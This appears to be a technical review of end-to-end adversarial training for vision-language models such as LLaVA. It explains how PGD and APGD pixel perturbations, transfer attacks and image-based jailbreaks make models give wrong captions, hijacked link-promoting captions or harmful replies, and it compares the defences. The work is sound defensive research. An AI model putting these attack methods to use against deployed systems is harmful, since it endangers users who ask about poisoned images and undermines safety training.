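# End-to-end adversarial training of vision-language models against pixel-space attacks

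## How altered images attack a vision-language model, and what adversarial training does

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a photograph. Anyone who can run the model and inspect its weights can compute small changes to an image's pixels that make the reply wrong or turn it into text of the attacker's choosing. A person looking at the image would barely notice the changes, if at all. Researchers call this a pixel-space attack because it alters the pixels and leaves the written prompt alone. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers compute such attacks against the current model throughout training and train it to produce the right text anyway. In end-to-end adversarial training, the attack runs through the whole VLM, and the training changes more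 than the part that processes the image.

### From pixels to words

Most of the research uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model with a typical design. Its first part is an image encoder called CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images to give similar vectors to matching pictures and texts. The second is a projector, a small network that maps the encoder's vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The third is the language model, Vicuna-7B.

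Suppose a user submits a photograph of a dog on a beach and asks for a description. The encoder takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels, cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide and outputs a feature vector for each of the 576 squares. The projector converts these into 576 vectors of the kind that normally stand for words. The language model processes them together with the user's prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It outputs one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the description is complete.

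Both the training of such a model and the attacks on it depend on a single quantity, the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds a given text. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, p, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

where x is the image, p the prompt, θ the model's weights and y a text of T tokens. If the model gives "a dog on a beach" a high probability, the loss for that caption is low. Every operation between the pixels and the loss is differentiable, so backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how each weight affects the loss, can do the same for each pixel. Ordinary training holds the image fixed and uses these derivatives to adjust the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

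Pixel values come in 256 levels, which is close enough to continuous for the gradient to guide an attacker well. An attacker who works on the prompt has to search among whole substitutions, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "dog" to "cat". An image of 336 × 336 pixels with three colour channels also contains 338,688 values, and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that the large number of inputs explains much of networks' weakness to such attacks. In a linear function with weights w, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by ε times the sum of all the |wᵢ|. That sum grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. Networks are not linear, but over short distances they behave enough like linear functions for the argument to apply. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*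 (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reproduces Goodfellow's best-known example, in which a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after a change of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, labels it "gibbon" with 99.3%.

An attacker can even compute the altered image without using the language model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open VLMs through their image encoders alone, which hold between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. They changed the pixels to shift the encoder's output, and the error then passed through the projector and the language model. This attack takes much less compute, and it shows that much of the weakness lies in the image encoder.

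### The budget and the attack algorithm

An attacker free to change anything could simply swap the photograph for another one. Research on pixel-space attacks therefore fixes a perturbation budget, ε. If δ is the change to the image, the usual rule is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The rule limits how much each pixel value can change but not how many values can change, and in practice nearly all of them do. Researchers write this limit, ε, as a fraction of the 0 to 255 scale that image files use for brightness. With ε = 4/255, each value can change by at most four levels.

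The standard way to spend this budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Fox and his co-authors write as follows, with α for the step size:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(\theta; x^{k}, p, y)\big)\right)$$

The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel value one step in the direction that raises the loss. The operator Π then clips any value that falls outside the budget or the valid brightness range.

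With a budget of 4/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel with the value 120 can end anywhere from 116 to 124. If brightening the pixel raises the loss at every step, the first step takes it to 122 and the second to 124. The third would take it to 126, outside the budget, so the algorithm clips it back to 124. If the gradient changed sign before the third step, as can happen once the other 338,687 values have moved too, the pixel would go back to 122. The algorithm uses only the gradient's sign, so a pixel with a large effect on the loss moves as far at each step as one with a tiny effect. The budget caps each value separately, so moving one pixel does not reduce how far another can move.

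PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. With a single full-sized step, it reduces to an older attack, the fast gradient sign method. A later version, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts its step size automatically, starting with long steps and shortening them when the loss stops rising.

### What attackers try to achieve

The same algorithm serves different purposes, depending on the text in the loss. In an untargeted attack, y is the correct caption or answer, and the attacker raises the loss on y until the model gives a wrong reply of any kind.

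In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the text the model should output and alters the image to lower that text's loss, stepping against the gradient instead of along it. In an example from *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), LLaVA's caption for a street photograph mentions a busy city street full of people and traffic. After the image is changed by at most 4/255, the caption becomes an instruction to visit a web link. The attack endangers innocent users who find the picture and ask a model about it.

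In a jailbreak, the attacker is instead the user, who pairs a harmful request that the model would normally refuse with an image computed to make a harmful reply more likely. These attackers have less reason to hide the alteration, since the image doesn't need to fool anyone else. Schlarmann and his co-authors point out that earlier jailbreak studies allowed far larger alterations than theirs did.

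Researchers often report such results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that produce the output the attacker wanted. Making a model give a wrong reply is much easier than making it give a specific one. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, Zini and colleagues made the four models misdescribe images in 93.0% to 99.8% of cases. Targeted attacks, which tried to make a model describe a different, randomly chosen image, succeeded in 2.0% of cases on Phi-3.5-Vision and 41.2% on Granite-Vision. Their conclusion that Phi-3.5-Vision is highly robust to targeted attacks seems too generous, since the same model failed 93% of the untargeted ones, and the targeted attack took only 50 steps and never used the language model's gradients. Malik and colleagues ran targeted attacks of 10,000 steps through the whole of an undefended LLaVA and reached success rates near 100% at both 4/255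 and 8/255. Their test was small (25 images with three target captions each) and used a different model, so the comparison only suggests that more steps and full access to the model explain much of the difference in success rates.

Researchers call full access to a model's weights a white-box setting. This is the natural setting for testing a defence, but attacks are also possible without it. In a transfer attack, the attacker perturbs an image until several public image encoders give it features like those of a target image, then submits it to a model the attacker cannot inspect. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on six current open models, including Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL3.5 8B, using 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs. An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the altered image's caption at least 0.5 out of 1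 for similarity to the target image's caption. With five public encoders and a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded in 76.2% of cases on average, ranging from 57.3% on Phi-4-reasoning-vision to 84.0% on Qwen3-VL. The same set-up averaged 53.2% on three commercial models.

Even with a threshold of 0.5, the judge rarely counted successes by chance, since a weak rival attack scored only 0.4% on the same pairs. With three encoders instead of five, success fell from 69.0% at a budget of 16/255 to 25.4% at 8/255. A transfer attack with a small budget is therefore unreliable, but it may still be enough for an attacker who can submit many images.

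### Why a robustness score is an upper bound

Untargeted attacks on captions and answers require graded scores of output quality. Researchers usually score captions with CIDEr, which compares short word sequences in the model's caption with those in several human captions of the same image and gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset. Higher is better, and a good model can exceed 100. For visual question answering (VQA), they usually measure accuracy against human answers. In the common version, ten people answer each question, and a reply earns full credit if at least three of them gave it and partial credit if one or two did. Researchers report each score on unaltered images (clean performance) and under a stated attack with a stated budget (robust performance).

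The undefended LLaVA performs far worse on attacked images than on clean ones. Malik and colleagues measured an average CIDEr of 100.34 on the clean images of two captioning datasets and 5.06 under APGD at 8/255. Average accuracy on four question-answering datasets fell from 54.55% to 12.48%. Schlarmann and colleagues had already shown that a smaller budget is enough, reducing the same model's CIDEr on the COCO dataset from 115.5 to 4.0 with changes of at most 2/255.

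A clean score is an estimate of how the model does on ordinary images. A robust score has a different standing. What a defender would like to have is the model's score s on the worst image the budget permits, and an attack only ever supplies one candidate:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} s(x+\delta) \;\le\; s(x+\delta_{\text{attack}})$$

The left side cannot be measured, because nobody can try every permitted image. The tables report the right side. If a second attack finds a worse result, the evaluator keeps that result and the score goes down; otherwise, the score stays the same. Every reported figure for robust performance is therefore an upper bound, and how tight it is depends on the effort put into the attack.

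The difference can be very large. Besides the undefended model, Malik and her co-authors... 

tested a LLaVA whose image encoder had been through FARE, a method of Schlarmann's group that makes the encoder alone robust. Under APGD at 8/255 its average caption score was 38.98, which looks like a respectable defence next to 5.06. Under a stronger test, APGD-Ensemble, it was 13.03. The model, the images and the budget were the same, and two thirds of the apparent robustness had gone.

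The plain APGD test runs for 100 steps at half precision and attacks a single reference caption. Such an attack can push the model from one correct wording to another, which still scores well against the remaining human captions. APGD-Ensemble, which follows a procedure from Schlarmann and colleagues, repeats the attack with several reference captions or answers. It sets aside images whose score has already dropped below a threshold and attacks the rest again at single precision, where small gradients are less likely to round to zero. This limits the computation needed, because the more demanding attack runs only on images where the lighter one failed.

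A weak test can also hide differences between defences. On OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, FARE and another robust encoder, Sim-CLIP, scored almost the same under APGD, at 22.92% and 22.96%. Under the stronger APGD-Ensemble, FARE scored 8.08% and Sim-CLIP scored 12.80%.

The results of Fox and colleagues on the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B are an example of a loose bound. They used PGD with 5 to 30 steps at half precision, and accuracy on 500 questions fell only from 87.4% to 79.0% at 8/255. On the same question dataset, Malik's team reduced the undefended 7B model's accuracy from 75.46% to 26.34% with APGD and to zero with APGD-Ensemble. The models differ, and so does the scoring, since Fox's team accepted any answer that contained, or formed part of, a single human answer. But the result at their largest budget shows that their attack was weak. At 255/255 an attacker may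 replace the picture with any other picture, and the model still scored 51.4%. The attack was therefore far from the worst case, and its results at small budgets are poor evidence of how robust the model is.

Bounds can be loose because the attack takes too few steps or because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients uninformative without removing the harmful images. PGD then fails to find those images, so the model appears highly robust until someone tests it with an attack that works around the masking.

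### Adversarial training

Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013. Goodfellow's group then introduced the fast gradient sign method and proposed training on the altered images it produces. In 2017, Aleksander Mądry and colleagues established the modern form of adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which treated attack and defence as one optimisation problem and used PGD to solve the attacker's part. For years researchers used the method on image classifiers, and later they applied it to CLIP's encoder. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) extended it to the stage at which a VLM learns to follow instructions about images, and they believed they were the first to do so.

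For a VLM the problem reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta, p, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the untargeted attack, which finds the permitted change that makes the correct text least probable for given weights. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it minimises the loss on the altered images. The expectation is over the training examples, each with an image, a prompt and a text.

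In each training step, the program draws a batch of examples and holds the weights fixed while it perturbs the images. It adds a small starting perturbation to each image, runs the images and prompts through the encoder, projector and language model, and computes the loss of the correct texts. It sends the gradient back through all three parts to the pixels, changes each pixel value by one signed step and clips it to the budget. It repeats this update a few times; Malik and colleagues use three steps and a budget of 4/255. The program then runs the finished images through the model once more, computes the gradient with respect to the weights being trained, and adjusts those weights to make the correct text more probable despite the perturbation. It discards the perturbed images and draws the next batch.

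Adversarial training has to discard the altered images after each update, because a perturbation exploits the weaknesses of one particular set of weights and the update changes those weights. A model trained on a fixed set of altered images could learn to handle those images and remain vulnerable to a new attack.

Adversarial training only approximates the inner maximum. Three steps of PGD find a damaging image but not the worst one, so the training doesn't guarantee robustness even within its own perturbation budget. A convincing test therefore has to use a much stronger attack on the finished model than the one used in training.

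The formula also does not specify the text y. For a caption or a question, y is the right answer for the unaltered image, but a harmful request has no right answer to restore, so y has to be a refusal.

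## What counts as training the whole model

Researchers use the phrase "end-to-end adversarial training" for quite different methods. Malik and colleagues apply it to a method that never changes the image encoder. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, apply it to one that starts by training the projector alone. The phrase conflates four separate design choices.

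The developer has to decide where to put the perturbation, which loss the attack maximises, and which weights to update. Most methods change the pixels, but it is possible to change the vectors that the language model receives instead. The loss can be the improbability of the correct text, or something closer to the image, such as how far the encoder's features have moved. This choice largely determines which modules the attack's gradient passes through. A loss on the text involves the encoder, the projector and the language model, whereas a loss on the encoder's features involves only the encoder. The updated weights need not lie in every module that the gradient passes through.

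Training can reasonably be called end-to-end if the attack changes pixels, its gradient passes through the whole VLM, and the update changes at least one module beyond the image encoder. Requiring every weight to change would exclude much of this work, because developers often train the language model with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

### Training the encoder alone

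FARE, the method of Schlarmann's group, falls clearly outside the definition. The name stands for "fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings", and the loss for an image x is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

Here φ is the encoder being trained and φ_Org is a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder. PGD searches for the permitted change to the image that moves φ's features furthest from the target, which is the features φ_Org gives the unaltered image. The training update then moves φ's features back toward that target. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten PGD steps and two passes over ImageNet. They needed no captions or class labels because φ_Org supplies the target.

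The same loss lets a developer put the new encoder into an existing VLM. LLaVA's projector and language model learned to read CLIP's features, and they would misread an encoder that represented images in some other way. But the unaltered image is itself one of the permitted images (δ = 0), so the maximum cannot be smaller than the value there:

$$\left\| \phi(x) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x) \right\|_2^2 \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x)$$

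Lowering the loss therefore keeps the features of both ordinary and perturbed images close to CLIP's. Schlarmann's team put the encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two VLMs with different language models, without retraining either.

An earlier method, TeCoA, lacks this constraint. It trains CLIP's encoder to classify perturbed ImageNet photographs by comparing their features with CLIP's embeddings of the class names. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, so training can change the length of the features without penalty, even though LLaVA uses the features without normalizing them. The loss also does not preserve distinctions outside ImageNet's classes. With encoders trained at 4/255, LLaVA's caption score on clean COCO images was 88.3 for TeCoA and 102.4 for FARE, compared with 115.5 for the original CLIP.

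FARE's guarantee is a little weaker than it looks because the formula, as written, treats φ(x) as one vector per image, in the space CLIP shares between images and texts, while LLaVA reads 576 vectors. A small change in the single vector doesn't strictly imply a small change in the 576. Clean scores drop fairly little, which is better evidence for the swap.

Sim-CLIP also trains only CLIP's encoder, on perturbed images, and keeps the features close to the original ones. Malik's team argue that this limits robustness, because an encoder that has to match CLIP's features cannot learn a more robust way of representing images. Their evidence is that encoders other researchers had trained adversarially without this constraint, on web-scale collections of captioned images, did far better in LLaVA than FARE did. But those encoders had also been trained on far more data. An unconstrained encoder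 trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did worse than FARE under APGD-Ensemble, with an average caption score of 7.26 against 13.03. It was a smaller network, so the comparison isn't clean, but dropping the constraint is evidently not enough by itself. A proper test would train the same encoder on the same dataset with and without the constraint, and fit a new projector and language model to each version.

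### Using text to train the encoder

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, present a method that is harder to place, because a language model takes part in the training but never changes. The attack is FARE's: ten steps of PGD, here with a budget of 2/255, push the encoder's features away from the original ones. A small VLM called TinyLLaVA, which combines LLaVA's type of CLIP encoder with a language model of 450 million parameters, then describes both versions of the image. Suppose it writes "a dog on a beach" for the clean image and "a man on a skateboard" for the perturbed one. The training treats the first description, y_w, as preferred and the second, y_l, as rejected:

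$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{adv}}, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\text{adv}}, p)} \right)$$

In this formula, π_θ is the probability the current model assigns to a text, π_ref is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls if the current model assigns a higher probability than the frozen copy to the good description of the clean image, or a lower probability to the bad description of the perturbed image. The loss adapts direct preference optimisation, which developers normally use to fit language models to human judgments. It trains the model not to describe a skateboard in the perturbed image, but doesn't train it to describe the dog there, so Liu's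 team add a second term that raises the probability of "a dog on a beach" when the model is given that image.

The gradient of both terms passes back through TinyLLaVA's language model and projector, but training updates only the encoder, which the team then moved into LLaVA-1.5-7B. Text therefore affects the defence but not the attack. AdPO does not meet the definition on either the path of the attack's gradient or the modules updated in training.

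In Liu and colleagues' comparison, LLaVA with the AdPO encoder scored 115.3 on clean COCO images and 47.6 under attack at 4/255, while a FARE encoder trained with the same budget scored 31.0 under that attack. The comparison's figures for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE exactly match those Schlarmann's team published in 2024 on all four datasets. Liu's team appear to have copied them rather than run the tests again, so a difference in the images or in the strength of the attack could explain part of the gap. AdPO still beat FARE when Malik's team tested both encoders under APGD-Ensemble, but they judged the two to be similarly limited.

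*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, by a separate group (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), brings in text without using a VLM. The group's method, DAFT, keeps FARE's distance term and adds a contrastive term, which pulls the features of a perturbed image towards CLIP's embedding of that image's caption and pushes them away from the most similar caption belonging to another image in the batch. The group argues that a distance between features does little by itself against attacks that target the match between image and text. DAFT still trains only the encoder, and the text passes through CLIP's text encoder, not through the language model that writes the reply.

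### Attacks that run through the whole model

Developers train LLaVA in two stages. They first train the projector on captioned images, then train the projector and language model on example questions and answers about images, a stage called instruction tuning. ΔLLaVA, from *Double Visual Defense* by Wang and colleagues, goes through instruction tuning on unperturbed images. Its adversarial training took place earlier, when the team trained its encoder, ΔCLIP, from scratch on web images that an attack perturbed to match the wrong captions. ΔLLaVA is therefore not an example of end-to-end adversarial training, even though the team trained every module anew. Because the projector and language model were trained on ΔCLIP's features, those features need not resemble CLIP's, but that training never included features of perturbed images.

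Δ²LLaVA has the same encoder but different instruction tuning. For each example, PGD perturbs the image to raise the loss on the correct answer, using gradients through the encoder, projector and language model. The update then trains all three, with LoRA for the language model and one twentieth of the base learning rate for the encoder. The usual LLaVA recipe freezes the encoder at this stage. Earlier research had found that instruction tuning can itself damage a model's safety training, so Wang's team suspected that a robust encoder alone might not protect the finished VLM and added this second layer of defence.

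Malik's team built a similar pair. Align combines a robust encoder with standard LLaVA training, and Align+AT uses perturbed images during instruction tuning. The attack on Align+AT runs through the whole model, but training updates only the projector and, through LoRA, the language model. Align+AT still meets the definition because its encoder was adversarially trained before it became part of the VLM, and the attack at every training step has to work against that encoder.

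Lu and colleagues' ProEAT, since renamed E2AT, only partly meets the definition. Its first stage uses an attack that maximises the distance between the projector's outputs for the clean and the perturbed image, and trains the projector to reduce that distance. This applies FARE's idea to the next module and involves no text. In the later joint stage, the attack targets a harmful text, and the training updates both the projector and the language model. Only this stage is end-to-end, and calling it so takes some interpretation, because the formula for the image attack compares the projector's output directly with the harmful text and leaves out the language model. The formula is presumably shorthand, since a text has no probability without a language model.

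### Attacks on vectors instead of pixels

*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeMLLM, which trains a VLM adversarially but without a pixel-space attack. The method places a block of adjustable vectors before a harmful request, where the image's vectors would normally go, and a second block after it, where an attacker might add text. An optimiser changes both blocks to make the opening of a compliant reply more probable than that of a refusal. The training then holds the blocks fixed and teaches the model to refuse. A further loss, on ordinary questions about ordinary images, preserves normal behaviour. Without it, InstructBLIP-13B's usefulness score fell from 7.34 out of 10 to 1.97, because the model refused so many harmless questions.

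Yin's team chose vectors to save computation, since a pixel attack has to run through the image encoder at every step. The trained models still resisted pixel attacks. Across six VLMs, the average success rate of ImgJP, a pixel-space jailbreak, fell from 64% to 1.5%. For a second pixel attack, VAA, it fell from 35.8% to 0.4%. Both attacks had full access to the models' weights. The tests were fairly small, with 100 requests for ImgJP and 40 for VAA, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies. Ordinary safety training did not provide the same protection. When LLaVA-7B was trained to refuse harmful requests, but with no attacks included in the training, ImgJP succeeded in 88% of cases, compared with 75% for the original model.

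A plausible explanation is that an image can reach the language model only as vectors, and the projector can produce only some of the vectors that a free optimiser can choose. A model trained against the wider range would then have faced attacks at least as hard as those an image can deliver, provided that the blocks of vectors are long enough to stand in for an image. The block in the image's place seems to matter. When Yin and colleagues left it out, the ImgJP attack succeeded against InstructBLIP-13B in 23% of cases instead of none, although the success rate against LLaVA-13B changed by only one percentage point.

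Side by side, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | What the attack changes | What the attack tries to do | Modules its gradient crosses | Modules updated | End-to-end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, Sim-CLIP | Pixels | Shift the encoder's features | Encoder | Encoder | No |
| AdPO | Pixels | Shift the encoder's features | Encoder | Encoder, using a text loss | No |
| ΔLLaVA | Pixels, only while training the encoder | Match images to wrong captions | Encoder | Encoder; the rest learns from clean images | No |
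| Δ²LLaVA | Pixels | Make the correct answer improbable | All three | Projector, language model (LoRA), encoder (slowly) | Yes |
| Align+AT | Pixels | Make the correct answer improbable | All three | Projector, language model (LoRA) | Yes |
| ProEAT, joint stage | Pixels and prompt | Make a harmful reply probable | All three | Projector, language model | Yes |
| SafeMLLM | Vectors around the prompt | Make a harmful reply probable | Language model | Projector, language model (LoRA) | No |

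### Why train beyond the encoder?

The argument for end-to-end training starts from the attacker's goal, which is to influence the model's output text, with changes to the features serving only as a means to do so.

FARE ignores that text. Its loss measures how far the features move, regardless of direction. Some movements greatly change the reply, such as one that makes a dog look like a cat, while others of the same length may change nothing the language model uses. FARE penalises both equally, although the attacker needs only the first kind. This objection applies less to AdPO and DAFT, which both use text to train an encoder. But neither uses the language model that the attacker will face, and AdPO's attack ignores text altogether.

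The next premise is that some movement of the features always remains. Any two images can be linked by a chain in which each image is within the budget of the next, so if the features never moved within the budget, the encoder would give every image the same features. But this argument covers all possible images, and a defender cares only about those near real photographs, so the remaining movement has to be measured there. At 4/255, Schlarmann's team found an average squared distance of 903.8 for the original CLIP and 81.9 for FARE. Taking square roots gives distances of about 30 and 9, so nearly a third of the movement remains.

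What this does to the reply depends on the rest of the model. If h stands for the encoder's features and Δh for a small movement in them, the text loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \nabla_h \mathcal{L} \cdot \Delta h, \qquad |\nabla_h \mathcal{L} \cdot \Delta h| \le \|\nabla_h \mathcal{L}\| \, \|\Delta h\|$$

An attack changes the model's output by at most the size of the shift in the encoder's features times the sensitivity of the projector and language model to that shift. Adversarially training the encoder alone reduces the shift but not the sensitivity. A projector and language model trained only on clean images may be very sensitive to feature changes that clean images never produce, and so amplify a small error. End-to-end training can make them less sensitive to the changes the attack produces.

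There is some direct evidence that later modules can learn to resist pixel attacks. Align and Align+AT have the same frozen encoder, so any advantage of Align+AT must come from the projector and the language model. Under the strongest attack, Align+AT scored 1.9 CIDEr points higher than Align and 4.3 percentage points higher in question answering. SafeMLLM also keeps its encoder frozen, and its projector learns only from ordinary images because the loss used to train refusal contains no image. Its resistance to pixel attacks must therefore come largely from the language model.

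But SafeMLLM trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and the case for training beyond the encoder is stronger for refusals than for captions. The harmful request arrives as text, so the model can recognise it however badly the encoder misreads the image. A caption depends on the image itself. If a perturbed image of a dog produced exactly the same features as an image of a cat, no amount of training after the encoder could teach the model to tell them apart.

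### Would a better encoder be enough?

Critics of the extra training can use the same inequality. If the encoder's output hardly moves, the product is small however sensitive the later modules are, and those modules have little left to learn. The scores from Malik's team partly support this objection. Under APGD-Ensemble, LLaVA's average caption score was 13.03 with FARE and 41.57 with Align, and adversarial instruction tuning then raised it to 43.5. About 94% of the total improvement therefore came before end-to-end training began. For question answering, the share was about 73%. These percentages somewhat overstate the encoder's contribution, because Align's projector and language model had also been fitted to its features.

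An experiment with random noise also suggests that most of the problem is in the features. Malik's team added noise to attacked images before an undefended LLaVA processed them. The cosine similarity between the projected features of attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71, and the model's scores rose from near zero to the level of robust models, with no change to its weights. The result did not extend to attackers who adapt fully to the defence. The experiment also gives some support to the opposing view. A similarity of 0.71 still leaves a large error, which the language model tolerated, so the error's direction, which FARE's loss ignores, seems to matter as well as its size.

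Encoder-only training also has the practical advantage that one robust encoder can work in several VLMs, as FARE's did, while end-to-end training must be repeated for each. Liu's team add that a whole VLM fine-tuned on fixed answers tends to overfit and perform worse on clean images.

An experiment could settle how much the later modules contribute. Researchers would take several encoders of increasing robustness and freeze each one. For each encoder, they would train the projector and language model twice on the same examples, once with clean images and once with perturbed ones. They would then attack each version through the whole model, generating new perturbations with the strongest attack available. If the objection is right, the gap in robustness between the two versions should close as the encoders improve. A gap that stays open would mean the later modules contribute something that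 a better encoder doesn't supply.

Align and Align+AT are one such pair, tested with one robust encoder on 500 images per dataset. The encoder of Δ²LLaVA also changed during instruction tuning, so its gain over ΔLLaVA cannot be credited to the later modules alone. The experiment would also need a third arm that replaces perturbed instruction tuning with further encoder training using the same amount of computation, because a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between the two.

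## Training on perturbed images with correct answers

Δ²LLaVA and Align+AT were both trained on perturbed images paired with the correct answers for the original images. Wang and colleagues call this method adversarial visual instruction tuning. It needs no new data, but it assumes that the attack doesn't change the correct answer. That assumption is safe for perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255, because a person would still describe the photograph the same way.

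### One training step

The language model processes the prompt and the answer as a single string of tokens, but the loss covers only the answer. If the loss included the prompt, the attack could raise the loss through a harmless change, making the user's question less probable.

In pseudocode, the training runs as follows:

```
for each batch of images x, prompts p and answers y:
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
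    repeat K times:
        loss ← −Σ log P(answer token | earlier tokens, x + δ, p)
        g ← gradient of loss with respect to δ    (weights fixed)
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        clip δ to [−ε, ε], and x + δ to valid brightness
    loss ← −Σ log P(answer token | earlier tokens, x + δ, p)
    update the trainable weights to lower loss    (δ fixed)
```

Wang's team trained two versions of Δ²LLaVA. Δ²LLaVA⁴ uses K = 3 and ε = 4/255, the same settings as Align+AT, and Δ²LLaVA⁸ uses K = 5 and ε = 8/255.

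The last line treats δ as a constant, although the attack computed δ from the current weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this. Under mild conditions, if δ is the true worst case, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at that perturbed image. With PGD, the equality holds only approximately.

This example reuses the image of the dog on the beach, with the answer "a dog on a beach". The probabilities are invented to show where the loss comes from.

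| Answer token | Probability, clean image | Loss | Probability, perturbed image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| dog | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| on | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| a | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| beach | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The attack raises the total loss from about 0.84 to 4.35, which cuts the probability of the whole caption from 43% to 1.3%. Nearly all of the increase in loss comes from "dog" and "beach", which depend on the picture, whereas grammar alone makes the second "a" likely.

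The weight update then mostly affects the same two words. The model gives each possible token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Raising the correct token's score lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability. The rate is 0.90 for "dog" and 0.80 for "beach", but only 0.05 for the second "a". Training consists of thousands of these small updates. After one update, the probabilities of "dog" and "beach" on this image might rise to 0.12 and 0.23, for a loss of 4.03.

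Each probability in the table is conditional on the correct words before it. The loss uses the probability of "beach" after "a dog on a", even if the model would have written "a man on a". A deployed model continues from its own words, so one early mistake can change the rest of a caption. The training loss doesn't measure this effect, so researchers judge the trained models on the captions and answers they generate.

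### Robust scores with and without the extra training

Two studies compared the method with ordinary instruction tuning of the same model. Wang's team compared ΔLLaVA with Δ²LLaVA, and Malik and colleagues compared Align with Align+AT. Both attacked 500 random images per dataset, using the sequence of weak and then strong attacks that Schlarmann's group devised. The table gives each score without and then with adversarial instruction tuning. The first two rows are CIDEr scores and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

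| Dataset | ΔLLaVA → Δ²LLaVA⁴, attack at 4/255 | ΔLLaVA → Δ²LLaVA⁸, attack at 8/255 | Align → Align+AT, attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 100.1 → 104.4 | 76.4 → 81.3 | 53.1 → 56.2 |
| Flickr30k | 62.2 → 63.3 | 44.6 → 45.0 | 30.0 → 30.8 |
| VQAv2 | 59.6 → 64.9 | 41.1 → 52.4 | 37.6 → 42.8 |
| TextVQA | 29.8 → 31.1 | 17.7 → 22.5 | 16.4 → 18.4 |
| OKVQA | not tested | not tested | 26.6 → 31.4 |
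| VizWiz | not tested | not tested | 23.0 → 28.2 |

The attack used the same budget as instruction tuning for the two versions of Δ²LLaVA, and twice the training budget for Align+AT. The gains of 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 percentage points mentioned earlier are averages over the Align+AT column.

All fourteen scores rose, but most rose only slightly. The exception is VQAv2 at 8/255, where Δ²LLaVA⁸'s accuracy was 11.3 percentage points higher than ΔLLaVA's. Wang's team trained Δ²LLaVA⁸ with the larger budget and more attack steps, and its scores on clean images fell more than Δ²LLaVA⁴'s did.

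The scores in different columns are not comparable. On COCO at 8/255, LLaVA with a FARE encoder scored 30.4 in Wang's tests and 17.9 in Malik's. The teams tested on different image samples, and Malik's team had retrained FARE at a higher resolution.

Whether the method appears to help Align depends on the attack. Under APGD alone at 4/255, the budget used in training, Align and Align+AT had average caption scores of 81.50 and 81.16 and average accuracies of 43.01% and 43.03%, respectively. Under APGD-Ensemble at the same budget, Align+AT scored 4.0 CIDEr points higher on COCO and 3.2 percentage points higher on VQAv2.

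Align and Align+AT score about the same under the single APGD attack at 4/255, partly because Align+AT starts about four CIDEr points lower on unaltered images. The attack lowers Align's score by 14.6 points and Align+AT's by 10.9. Under a stronger attack, both models lose more, and the gap between their losses exceeds the gap between their clean scores, so Align+AT scores higher. The extra training would have brought almost no benefit in a deployment where only weak attacks are expected.

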